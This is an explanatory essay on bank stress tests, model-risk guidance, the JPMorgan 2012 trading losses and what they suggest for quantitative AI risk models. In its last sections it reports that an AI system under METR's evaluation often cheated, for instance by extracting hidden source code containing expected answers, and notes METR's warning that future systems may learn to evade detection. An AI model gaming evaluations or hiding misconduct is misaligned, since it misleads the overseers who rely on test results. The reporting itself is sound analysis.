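The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required regular stress tests, and from 2011 the Federal Reserve used them in a yearly review of large banks' capital plans. The Fed now calculated most losses with its own models, using detailed data from the banks. It also made the scenario harsher when the economy was doing well, by requiring unemployment to peak at 10 percent or more. Unemployment therefore had to rise by at least four points if it started at 6 percent, and by at least six if it started at 4 percent. VaR estimates, by contrast, fall when markets are calm.

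Until 2020 a bank could fail the review if it had too little capital left at the end of the scenario, or if the Federal Reserve raised a qualitative objection to its planning and risk management. The Federal Reserve could restrict dividends and other payments to shareholders for either reason. In 2014 it rejected Citigroup's plan on qualitative grounds, although the bank had enough capital under the test. Before 2007, a qualitative review could have caught the problem at a bank like UBS, whose capital looked adequate only because its risk reports left out its largest position.

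Banks complained that the qualitative assessment was subjective and that the review was separate from their ordinary capital requirements. In 2020 the Federal Reserve dropped the qualitative objection, made the assessment part of routine supervision, and introduced the stress capital buffer. A bank's buffer is the fall in its capital ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. If a bank's ratio falls from 12 percent to 9 percent in the test and its planned dividends equal 0.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.5 percent. Its total requirement is then 8 percent, including the basic minimum of 4.5 percent for common equity but not any surcharge for the largest banks.

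The buffer made the rules more predictable, but Barr later thought it had made the stress tests less valuable. Supervisors could no longer give as much weight to a bank's unusual features. Model results also now directly affected how much capital a bank had to hold, which gave banks more reason to contest the model or arrange their assets to suit it.

### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

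The United States had based capital requirements on a stress test once before. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), which regulated the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, required them to hold enough capital to survive a scenario of falling house prices. The government took control of both companies in September 2008.

Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, two of the three economists who had studied Lehman's forecasts, worked with Scott Frame to examine how OFHEO's test treated 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, they found two main faults. OFHEO left the model and its parameters unchanged for as long as the rule was in force, and its house-price scenario was too mild.

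A stress test can miss losses entirely if its scenario is too mild. Suppose a household owes $170,000 on a $200,000 house. If prices fall by 10 percent, the house is worth $180,000, and selling it still repays the loan. If they fall by 30 percent, the house is worth $140,000, and the lender loses at least $30,000 when the borrower defaults. A test that assumes a 10 percent fall would show no loss on this loan, even though that fall is a third as large as the 30 percent fall.

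An outdated model compounds the error. If the scenario puts only a third as many borrowers in this position as actually end up there, and the model assumes they default half as often as they do, the estimate of defaults is a sixth of the actual number. A regulator that corrected only one fault would still estimate just a third or half of the defaults.

OFHEO had published its stress test in full. In *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013) described the test as complex and said it "failed spectacularly". Publication let researchers work out afterwards what had gone wrong, but it had not led OFHEO to correct the model in time.

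### Silicon Valley Bank and rising interest rates

By 2023 the Federal Reserve's scenarios were severe on unemployment and house prices, but Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed after losses caused by rising interest rates. SVB, a Californian bank for technology companies, had taken in large deposits in 2020 and 2021 and put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds while rates were low. The bonds had almost no default risk, but their market value fell as the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 4.5 percent a year later. By the end of 2022 SVB had about $15 billion of unrecognised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its $16 billion of equity. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold other securities at a loss. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of its deposits,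 and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

In the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022, short-term interest rates stayed near zero. In the 2023 scenario, which it published a month before SVB failed, they fell back to near zero. Supervisors had a recession in mind, and central banks normally cut rates in a recession, so the assumption was reasonable. But a scenario with falling rates shows a gain on the kind of bonds that brought SVB down, which made them look like protection. The price of a ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year rises by about 7 percent if market rates fall to 0.75 percent, but drops by about 20 percent if they rise to 4 percent.

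SVB didn't take part in either test. Congress had relaxed the rules in 2018 for banks with less than $250 billion of assets, and the Federal Reserve then decided to test those with $100 billion to $250 billion only every second year. In 2021 SVB became large enough to be tested, but because of transition periods its first test would have been in 2024.

Including SVB in a test with rising rates might still not have exposed the problem. Accounting rules allowed the bank to value bonds at cost if it intended to hold them to maturity, so a fall in their price would not have lowered its capital ratio. To expose the problem, supervisors would also have had to assume that depositors would withdraw their money quickly enough to force the bank to sell the bonds. These tests measure capital, whereas the danger at SVB, as at AIG, was a sudden need for cash.

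Supervisors can reduce the risk of overlooking a danger by testing more scenarios, though someone still has to think of each one. While Barr was in charge of supervision, the Federal Reserve ran extra scenarios that did not affect capital requirements, including stagflation (high inflation in a weak economy) and the failure of large nonbank financial firms.

### The dispute over publishing the models

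In December 2024 five trade groups sued the Federal Reserve over the tests. They said the models were "adopted in secret" and produced unexplained changes in capital requirements, according to Banking Dive. American Banker's *Banks sue Fed over stress tests* quotes the groups telling the court that they supported a capital buffer based on the results. They wanted the Federal Reserve to let the public comment on how it calculated those results.

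There is a serious fairness argument for disclosing the Federal Reserve's stress test models. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, raising the capital buffer by one percentage point requires another $10 billion of capital. If the increase comes from a model the bank cannot examine, the bank cannot tell whether it has become riskier or the Federal Reserve has made a mistake. Disclosure might also let outsiders spot errors that the Federal Reserve's staff had missed.

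In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its stress-test models and each year's scenarios for comment. Barr, by then an ordinary member of its board, voted against the proposal. He had said in September that the Federal Reserve already disclosed a lot about its methods, and that full disclosure would amount to giving banks the questions before the exam.

Barr gave an example of how banks respond to a test they can predict. In the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term hedges that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test scenario. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession was very unlikely, yet buying them reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But a bank would have had to keep renewing the hedges, which would have become prohibitively expensive once a real recession began. Barr said supervisors eventually stopped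 such attempts.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, also objected to the new proposal because he thought banks would complain about assumptions that raised their capital requirements and keep quiet about those that were too lenient, so each round of comments would weaken the test. He argued that banks might also neglect their own risk models and crowd into whatever assets the published models treated as safe. Before the crisis, banks had similarly crowded into AAA tranches, whose low risk weights regulators had published.

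Part of the disagreement was about how much the proposed models would raise banks' projected capital ratios. The models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised them by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, equivalent to roughly $115 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve replied that a new model of banks' revenue would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model relied on the industry's own estimates, which banks would have reason to make optimistic.

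Barr also cited Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a warning that a published test becomes rigid. Their case supports him only in part. OFHEO's test was public and out of date, but a secret model can go out of date too, and the Federal Reserve planned to seek comments every year. The case does show that disclosure alone doesn't keep a test accurate. Supervisors may also put off changes they know they need if every change takes months of consultation.

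Barr's alternative was to stop using the tests to set capital requirements. Supervisors could then keep the models private and change the scenarios freely, while a fixed rule set the buffer at a level that kept total capital the same. Banks would have less to gain from gaming the test, and the legal case for publishing the models would disappear. Barr acknowledged that a fixed buffer would reflect each bank's particular risks less closely.

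### The new rules of 2026

The 2026 test was the first under the new approach. Its scenario had unemployment rising to 10 percent, house prices falling by about 30 percent and commercial property prices by 39 percent (RegReport, *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests*, 2026). Barr had called the proposed version one of the less stressful so far. In the June results, banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform (Campbell, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, 2026). A milder scenario, more lenient models and safer banks could each produce that result.

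The results did not change any bank's capital buffer because the board had voted in February to keep the existing ones until 2027, when it could use models that had been through public comment. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, saying that the delay left banks with outdated requirements and exemplified the stagnation he had predicted.

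Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as head of supervision, said the reforms would end an "opaque and unnecessarily unpredictable framework" (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*). The board adopted them by six votes to one on 30 September (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The trade groups dropped their lawsuit on 3 December (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

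The Federal Reserve must now ask for comments each year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* also reports that banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and that the one that causes a bank the larger loss will count. This should make it harder for a bank to protect itself against a single known scenario.

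From 2028 the Federal Reserve will also average each bank's last two results when it sets the buffer. It expects the reforms to halve the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements without materially changing their total. Averaging alone could have this effect. If *x*ₜ is the result in year *t*, the average changes from one year to the next by

(*x*ₜ + *x*ₜ₋₁)/2 − (*x*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ₋₂)/2 = (*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₂)/2.

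If results in different years are independent and equally variable, the change in a two-year average is half as volatile as the change in a single year's result. However, a buffer based on the average responds more slowly to real changes in risk. If a bank's projected loss rises by two percentage points because it has bought riskier assets, its buffer rises by only one point in the first year.

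## Rules on model risk and JPMorgan's trading losses of 2012

Capital rules and stress tests limit the damage when a bank's model is wrong. American supervisors also wanted banks to choose, check and use their models more carefully. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, set out their expectations in *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known to bankers as SR 11-7. Nine months later an office of JPMorgan Chase adopted a faulty VaR model, and the office's credit trades later lost at least $6.2 billion.

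### The guidance of 2011

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition included methods whose inputs came from expert judgment, as long as the output was a number. Lehman's house-price scenarios, whose probabilities were likely the analysts' own opinion, would have counted as a model and needed the same checks as a VaR calculation.

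The supervisors named two main sources of model risk. A model may contain fundamental errors, as Moody's tranching tools did when they set the cushion for a B2 rating too low. Or people may misuse a sound model or misunderstand its limits, as AIG did when it treated an estimate of default losses as an estimate of everything its swaps could cost. A statistician can find the first kind of fault by checking the formulas, but finding the second requires someone who knows what decisions the bank makes with the results.

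Banks were to validate each model before relying on it and review it at least once a year. Validators would examine the design and the evidence for it, compare the model's estimates with what later happened, and check whether markets or products had changed since the model was built. They were generally to be people who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. The supervisors thought validation was especially important in good times, when loss estimates can become too optimistic. If a bank lacked the data to test a model properly, its staff had to tell senior managers. At UBS, that would have meant telling the board that the bank's largest position had no useful price history.

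The Federal Reserve's guiding principle for managing model risk was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. It wrote that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. UBS's mortgage analysts had the competence to question the bank's CDOs but little influence over the desk that held them. Many of the quants who criticised the Gaussian copula worked for banks whose traders earned bonuses by using it.

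### A portfolio over its limit

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, originally meant to gain value when borrowers got into financial trouble. In late 2011 managers wanted to reduce the portfolio's capital requirement. Closing positions would have been expensive, so the traders added new ones that were supposed to offset the old. The portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months, according to the March 2013 report of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

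According to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, the positions of one trader, Bruno Iksil, pushed the Chief Investment Office (CIO) over its value-at-risk (VaR) limit for four days in a row in January 2012. Senior executives approved a temporary increase in the limit because they expected a new model to lower the office's VaR soon. When the new model took effect at the end of the month, the CIO's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not cut their positions.

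The traders argued that the old model overstated their risk. A model can be too cautious on ordinary days, as UBS's probably was before 2007. But a trading office that is over its limit has reason to make this complaint even when it is false.

### Dividing by the sum

In January 2013 a task force of the bank's managers published its report on the losses. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) noted that the report laid part of the blame on a formula error in the spreadsheet that calculated VaR. The model needed the relative change in certain rates from one day to the next. If *r*₀ is the old rate and *r*₁ the new one, the analyst meant to divide the change by the average of the two:

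(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / ((*r*₁ + *r*₀)/2).

The spreadsheet divided it by their sum instead:

(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (*r*₁ + *r*₀).

Dividing the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, instead of by their average, halves the result. If a rate rises from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, the change is 0.2 and the average is 2.1, so the correct answer is 9.5 percent. The spreadsheet would divide by 4.2 and give 4.8 percent. Halving every daily change also halves the measured volatility and VaR.

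The mistake's share of the fall in VaR is uncertain, because the new method was supposed to give lower figures anyway. If the mistake halved every volatility that mattered, the new method without it would have produced about the same VaR as the old one, and the whole reduction would have come from an arithmetical error. People in the CIO had expected a large reduction, so they had little reason to look for an error.

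JPMorgan reported an average VaR of $67 million for the CIO in the first quarter. On 10 May 2012 it announced that it had gone back to the old model, which put the average at $129 million.

### How the model won approval

JPMorgan had an independent group that reviewed models, as SR 11-7 recommended. According to the task force, the reviewers saw that staff were copying data between spreadsheets by hand and that this could cause errors. They approved the new model anyway, on the understanding that the CIO would automate the process.

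The analyst who built the model had never built a VaR model before, and he worked for the traders, which did not break the bank's policy. He felt "rushed" and "under a lot of pressure", according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate report. Some of the traders' risk managers told the task force that they did not consider themselves independent enough to challenge the CIO's practices. The office's risk committee met infrequently, and its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions. Although the model had passed a formal review, the CIO lacked all three conditions for effective challenge.

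The website Forensic Legibility points out that reviewers also gave too little weight to who had asked for the new method when they considered whether it was defensible. The request came from the office whose risk the limit was supposed to restrain, and the method determined whether that office was within the limit. Finding the division error would not have solved this problem, because there are usually several defensible ways to calculate VaR, and a trading desk can propose the one that gives the lowest figure.

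A bank can protect itself without knowing which model is right. If a new model halves the VaR of the same positions, the bank can halve the limit too. Under that rule, the CIO would have stayed over its limit until it reduced its positions. A bank could also forbid any office that is over its limit to change its model, although this would sometimes keep a bad model in use for longer.

The OCC had helped to write SR 11-7 less than a year before JPMorgan told it, in January, that a new model would reduce the CIO's VaR by 44 percent. The Senate subcommittee criticised the OCC for not following this up.

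### More than 330 breaches

Even an accurate VaR would not have predicted the final loss, which was 47 times the old model's estimate of $132 million for a bad day. But enforcing the limit in January would have stopped the portfolio from growing while it was still much smaller.

Risk measures other than VaR also showed trouble. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits between January and April 2012. One limit capped how much the portfolio could gain or lose from a small change in the cost of default protection. By mid-April the traders had exceeded it by more than 1,000 percent. CIO staff responded that the measure was out of date and needed replacing.

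In February, another model, the comprehensive risk measure, estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year in very bad conditions. A CIO risk manager wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The figure was close to the eventual loss partly by coincidence, because the model was estimating an outcome so bad that it should almost never occur. The figure was still a reason to find out what had changed in the portfolio. People overruled this warning from the model, as S&P's analysts had overruled their model when it allowed only small AAA tranches.

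Backtesting was less likely to expose the faulty VaR model because the traders also influenced the losses that supervisors and risk managers would have compared it with. The traders valued many positions at prices that made their losses look smaller, and JPMorgan later reduced its first-quarter profit by $459 million to correct this. SR 11-7 asked for models to be checked independently, but a backtest also needs prices that are set independently of the traders.

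### JPMorgan's reputation for judgment

JPMorgan had largely stayed out of subprime CDOs before the crisis. It came through 2008 with a reputation for quality risk management, according to the Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses*. On 13 April 2012 its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, dismissed press reports about trades by the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO) as a "tempest in a teapot", but by July the bank's own task force had concluded in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that the CIO's "judgment, execution and escalation" had been poor.

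Managers' sources of information may help explain the change. In 2006 the warning about subprime loans came from the arm that collected mortgage payments, which had no CDO position to defend. In 2012 senior managers relied heavily on the CIO for information about the CIO's own trades. Dimon was in charge both times, so his presence alone did not ensure good decisions. The comparison covers only one bank and two episodes, but it suggests that "good judgment" is an unreliable description of a whole firm.

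The loss was also small compared with the losses of 2007 and 2008. JPMorgan still made a profit of about $21 billion in 2012. It could absorb the loss because it had plenty of other income and capital, which protect a bank regardless of how good its models are.

The JPMorgan case shows that a bank's review group can review a model and still approve it when nobody has tested it properly. This one failure doesn't prove that SR 11-7 was useless. The guidance may have prevented other losses, but outsiders rarely hear about the models that reviewers reject.

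### The replacement of SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the fifteen-year-old SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps the principle of effective challenge by people with expertise, independence and standing, but is less demanding in several ways.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
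|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All those the Federal Reserve supervised, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion of assets |
| Definition of a model | Quantitative methods, including those with inputs from expert judgment | "Complex" quantitative methods, excluding simple arithmetic such as that in spreadsheets |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how the bank uses it |
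| Who validates | Generally staff with no role in building or using the model | Rigour of the review matters more than the bank's organisation |

The new definition of a model excludes spreadsheet arithmetic, the kind of calculation that JPMorgan got wrong. The CIO's VaR model would still have counted as a model because it applied statistical theory, but the error was in a single division. A bank might decide that a spreadsheet feeding such a model is simple arithmetic and leave it off its list of models to check.

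SR 26-2 also allows for cases in which an "urgent business need" leads a bank to use a model before it has been fully validated. The bank should then inform the people affected and consider limiting the model's use. This exception is sensible if markets have changed and the old model no longer works, but the CIO could have described its need as urgent in January 2012.

The agencies also wrote that they would not criticise a bank merely for not following the guidance. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law caused by poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds a weak validation process must therefore show that it makes the bank unsafe, which is harder to do before the bank has lost money.

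There is a reasonable case for the revision. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that SR 11-7 was designed to fight the risk of using bad models, whereas SR 26-2 also accounts for the risk of not using models. Slow approval can keep an outdated model in place, and the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had shown how much damage an outdated model can do. SR 26-2 also keeps the 2011 guidance's warning that models can fail together if they share data, methods or assumptions. Before 2008, many models relied on the same assumption that house prices would rise.

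### AI models under the new guidance

SR 26-2 applies to AI such as a machine-learning program that estimates a borrower's chance of default, but not to generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision. The agencies called these excluded systems "novel and rapidly evolving" and told banks to choose suitable controls through their general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

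In June, examiners were already asking banks about AI in routine examinations without waiting for new guidance, drawing on rules for model risk, outside suppliers and consumer protection, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). That month Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already had some of the tools they needed.

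By October the three federal agencies were asking what limits banks placed on AI agents, whether people took part in key decisions and how a bank could shut an agent down (Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026)). The FDIC separately sought comments on its technology examinations, in a request that mentioned agentic AI (FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*). These questions go beyond the usual validation of a risk model, such as comparing a VaR figure with the next day's loss, because a bank also has to control what an agent can do when it can move money or change computer systems.

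## What the financial case suggests for AI risk models

Bank examiners ask how a bank controls the AI it uses, while researchers are trying to estimate the harm that AI systems could do to society, for example by helping criminals carry out cyberattacks. Like banks' models before the crisis, the researchers' models turn uncertain inputs into precise figures for losses that may be rare and very large. Some of these researchers look to banking for methods or warnings.

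### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined scientific reports that give a tiny probability for a catastrophe. Such a figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the probability a reader needs is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

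Suppose a report gives the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe. The last term of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates and for a less reliable argument.

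| Calculated probability | Flaw: 1 in 1,000. Catastrophe if flawed: 1 in 1,000 | Flaw: 1 in 100. Catastrophe if flawed: 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

Serious flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They distinguished errors in theory, model and calculation. The financial cases fit this division well, although their paper does not discuss them. AIG's model left out collateral calls, a model error, and JPMorgan's spreadsheet divided by the wrong number, a calculation error.

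When an estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean a lower true probability holds only for ordinary estimates. Another objection is that no evidence could ever reassure anyone, because every argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues replied that a second, independent argument helps. If each argument has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the probability of catastrophe in the first example falls to about one in 500 million. But if half of each argument's chance of error comes from an assumption they share, the probability of catastrophe falls only to one in two million.

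Kay (2015), in *It's too risky to rely on financial risk models*, similarly wrote that, in finance, extreme outcomes result much more often from "off-model" events than from vanishingly small probabilities. AIG's standard allowed about one chance in 670 of having to pay anything in a severe recession. If AIG's model had one chance in ten of being seriously wrong, and one chance in five of having to pay in that case, the overall probability of having to pay was about one in 47.

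The argument is weaker against large estimates, as the bottom row of the table shows. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Model error is therefore a weak reason to dismiss those warnings, though a much better reason to doubt a developer who claims that the chance of disaster is one in a billion.

### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

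The research group SaferAI has published one of the most detailed quantitative models of AI risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each type, expected yearly damage is

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack.

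If 100 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000, the expected annual damage is $50 million. If AI raises each of the four factors by a quarter, the damage rises to $122 million.

The team first used incident data, case studies and expert reviews to estimate these factors for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They divided each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so its probability of success is the product of each step's probability of success, given that the previous step worked.

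The team then needed to know how AI would change the factors. They used two benchmarks as indicators of AI's ability, Cybench, which consists of hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which consists of real software vulnerabilities. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached considered ransomware attacks on small businesses. These experts estimated the value of each factor if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. Each expert had to consider 50 combinations of factor and task for this one type of attack.

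For the other eight, the team prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with profiles of five imaginary experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo simulation drew random values from a probability distribution fitted to each estimate. Each draw used a single expert's estimates for all the factors, so if an expert was pessimistic about several factors, the simulation kept those pessimistic estimates together. The result is a range for the expected damage, and the range generally widens as the AI becomes more capable.

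In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage. It lowered the damage from ransomware attacks on large companies and from state espionage. Murray and colleagues traced this partly to the AI estimators' belief that current tools would get in skilled attackers' way, and partly to the ranges they gave, which were often narrower and more symmetric than those in the baseline. For quantities such as damage per attack, the model uses a distribution with mean

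(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline has a lowest value of $1 million, a most likely value of $2 million and a highest value of $30 million, which gives a mean of $6.5 million. If an estimator thinks AI raises the most likely value to $2.5 million but gives a range of only $1.5 million to $4 million, the mean falls to $2.6 million. The estimator expects a typical attack to do more damage, but the modeled risk falls because the new range leaves out the extreme losses.

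The results also depended on who made the estimates. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, the human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the AI estimators did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

Murray and colleagues call their figures illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think the model is more useful for comparing risks and deciding which defences to prioritise. They acknowledge that it leaves out new defences, safeguards that might stop attackers from using the AI, and entirely new kinds of attack. Damage per attack probably has a fat tail, which they would prefer to model separately because extreme losses are hard to estimate intuitively.

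### One AI system and three time horizons

The benchmark results that go into a risk model also depend on choices. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. But the system often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

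METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

Suppose a system attempts ten tasks that would each take a person eight hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 67 percent if the tester discards those attempts and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is therefore below eight hours under the first rule and above eight hours under the other two.

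Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the lowest figure for GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's, while the highest was nearly seven working weeks. METR said none of the figures was a robust measurement, but it concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI that the system was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

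Banks' risk estimates also varied with the method. *Blame the models* (Danielsson, 2008) showed that common VaR models gave very inconsistent forecasts even in what may be the easiest modelling exercise. Danielsson remarked that having a number seemed to matter more than having a correct one. The capital formula required a bank to choose a single figure, whereas METR could publish all three figures and explain why it trusted none of them.

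### Borrowing the banks' tools

Some researchers propose applying financial risk measures directly to AI. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) applies VaR to AI risks with legal, operational and financial consequences. This could suit a company with records of what its frequent small errors cost. It would work much less well for catastrophes, because VaR ignores the size of the worst losses.

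*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion to SaferAI's cyberattack study, compares finance with nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity and submarines. It presents expected shortfall as a better measure of extreme risk than VaR and describes stress tests as a backstop to banks' probability estimates. All five industries combine probability estimates with tests of fixed scenarios, and the paper argues that AI developers should do the same.

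For the most severe harms, the paper argues that the probability must be zero, which would require a proof of safety. It acknowledges that nobody can yet prove this for advanced AI. Even a proof would be subject to model error, because it would rule out disaster only under certain assumptions, and one of them could be wrong.

The same paper suggests using copulas to estimate how likely several AI agents are to fail together, but warns that choosing the right one can be difficult. The choice matters most for rare events, where the Gaussian and Student's *t* copulas gave very different results for companies. Credit modellers had some records of companies defaulting, but without records of AI agents failing together, a modeller would have little basis for choosing a copula.

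*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) borrows banks' rules on model risk, including effective challenge by informed, independent critics. It argues that nothing in these rules is specific to finance, and that people generally can't list an AI agent's dangerous scenarios in advance. The Federal Reserve's stress tests had the same limitation before Silicon Valley Bank failed.

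### How far the comparison holds

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Historical Failures in Quantified Risk Management*, an unsigned web page, compares the failures of VaR with possible failures of AI risk estimates. The parallels it lists are poor data, fat tails, false assumptions of independence and weak incentives to report risk honestly. These are plausible, but they don't show that AI estimates are wrong for the same reasons.

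Financial and AI risk modeling differ most in their data. A bank could compare its VaR with its trading results every day. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based partly on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that researchers can't check models of AI catastrophes this way, because the catastrophes haven't happened and the models are meant to help avoid them.

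For extreme losses, however, banks' advantage was smaller than it looks. *Causal Data Science for Financial Stress Testing* (2017) cites a Federal Reserve analysis in which banks' average losses never exceeded VaR between December 2003 and April 2007, then exceeded it six times by March 2008. More than three years of daily results had tested the models only on ordinary losses.

Researchers can still check parts of a model. Lehman's analysts estimated mortgage losses well for a given fall in house prices, even though they could not say how likely the fall was. Similarly, an experiment can measure how much AI improves people's success at one step of a cyberattack, even if nobody knows how many attacks will follow. Murray and colleagues caution that such experiments are expensive, impractical for the most advanced state operations, and limited to AI systems that already exist.

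When modellers lack data on a risk, they may borrow data from elsewhere. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes using distributions from other fields that seem similar. UBS did something comparable when it judged super-senior tranches by the history of other AAA securities. Borrowed data can be better than none, but the result depends on a judgment of similarity that modellers can't check using that data.

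Shared errors are a closer parallel. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, which they consider rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Suppose an attack has five steps that must all succeed, each with a 50 percent chance, and AI is equally likely to raise a step's chance to 90 percent or leave it unchanged. If the effects on different steps are independent, the average chance of a successful attack is 17 percent. If AI helps with all five steps or none, the average is 31 percent. As with a CDO, someone could assess every component correctly and still badly underestimate the overall risk.

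Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different structures. If the models disagree, researchers can look for the assumption responsible. Agreement should increase confidence, but it means little if all the models share a mistake, as many did about house prices before 2008. Five imaginary experts generated by one AI model may also share mistakes. Jackson and colleagues also see a circularity in using AI to estimate the risks of AI.

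Behaviour can also change in response to danger. VoxEU's *when risk models hallucinate* argues that extreme financial losses are not random, because banks stop pursuing profit and concentrate on survival when a crisis approaches. Attackers and defenders also adapt to each other, but Jackson and colleagues find that most AI risk models describe a single moment. An AI system might also behave differently because of the tests. METR warned that if future systems show fewer signs of misconduct, they may have learned to evade detection. Mortgage bonds can't change their behaviour in response to being rated, although bankers did choose bonds to suit the rating agencies' models.

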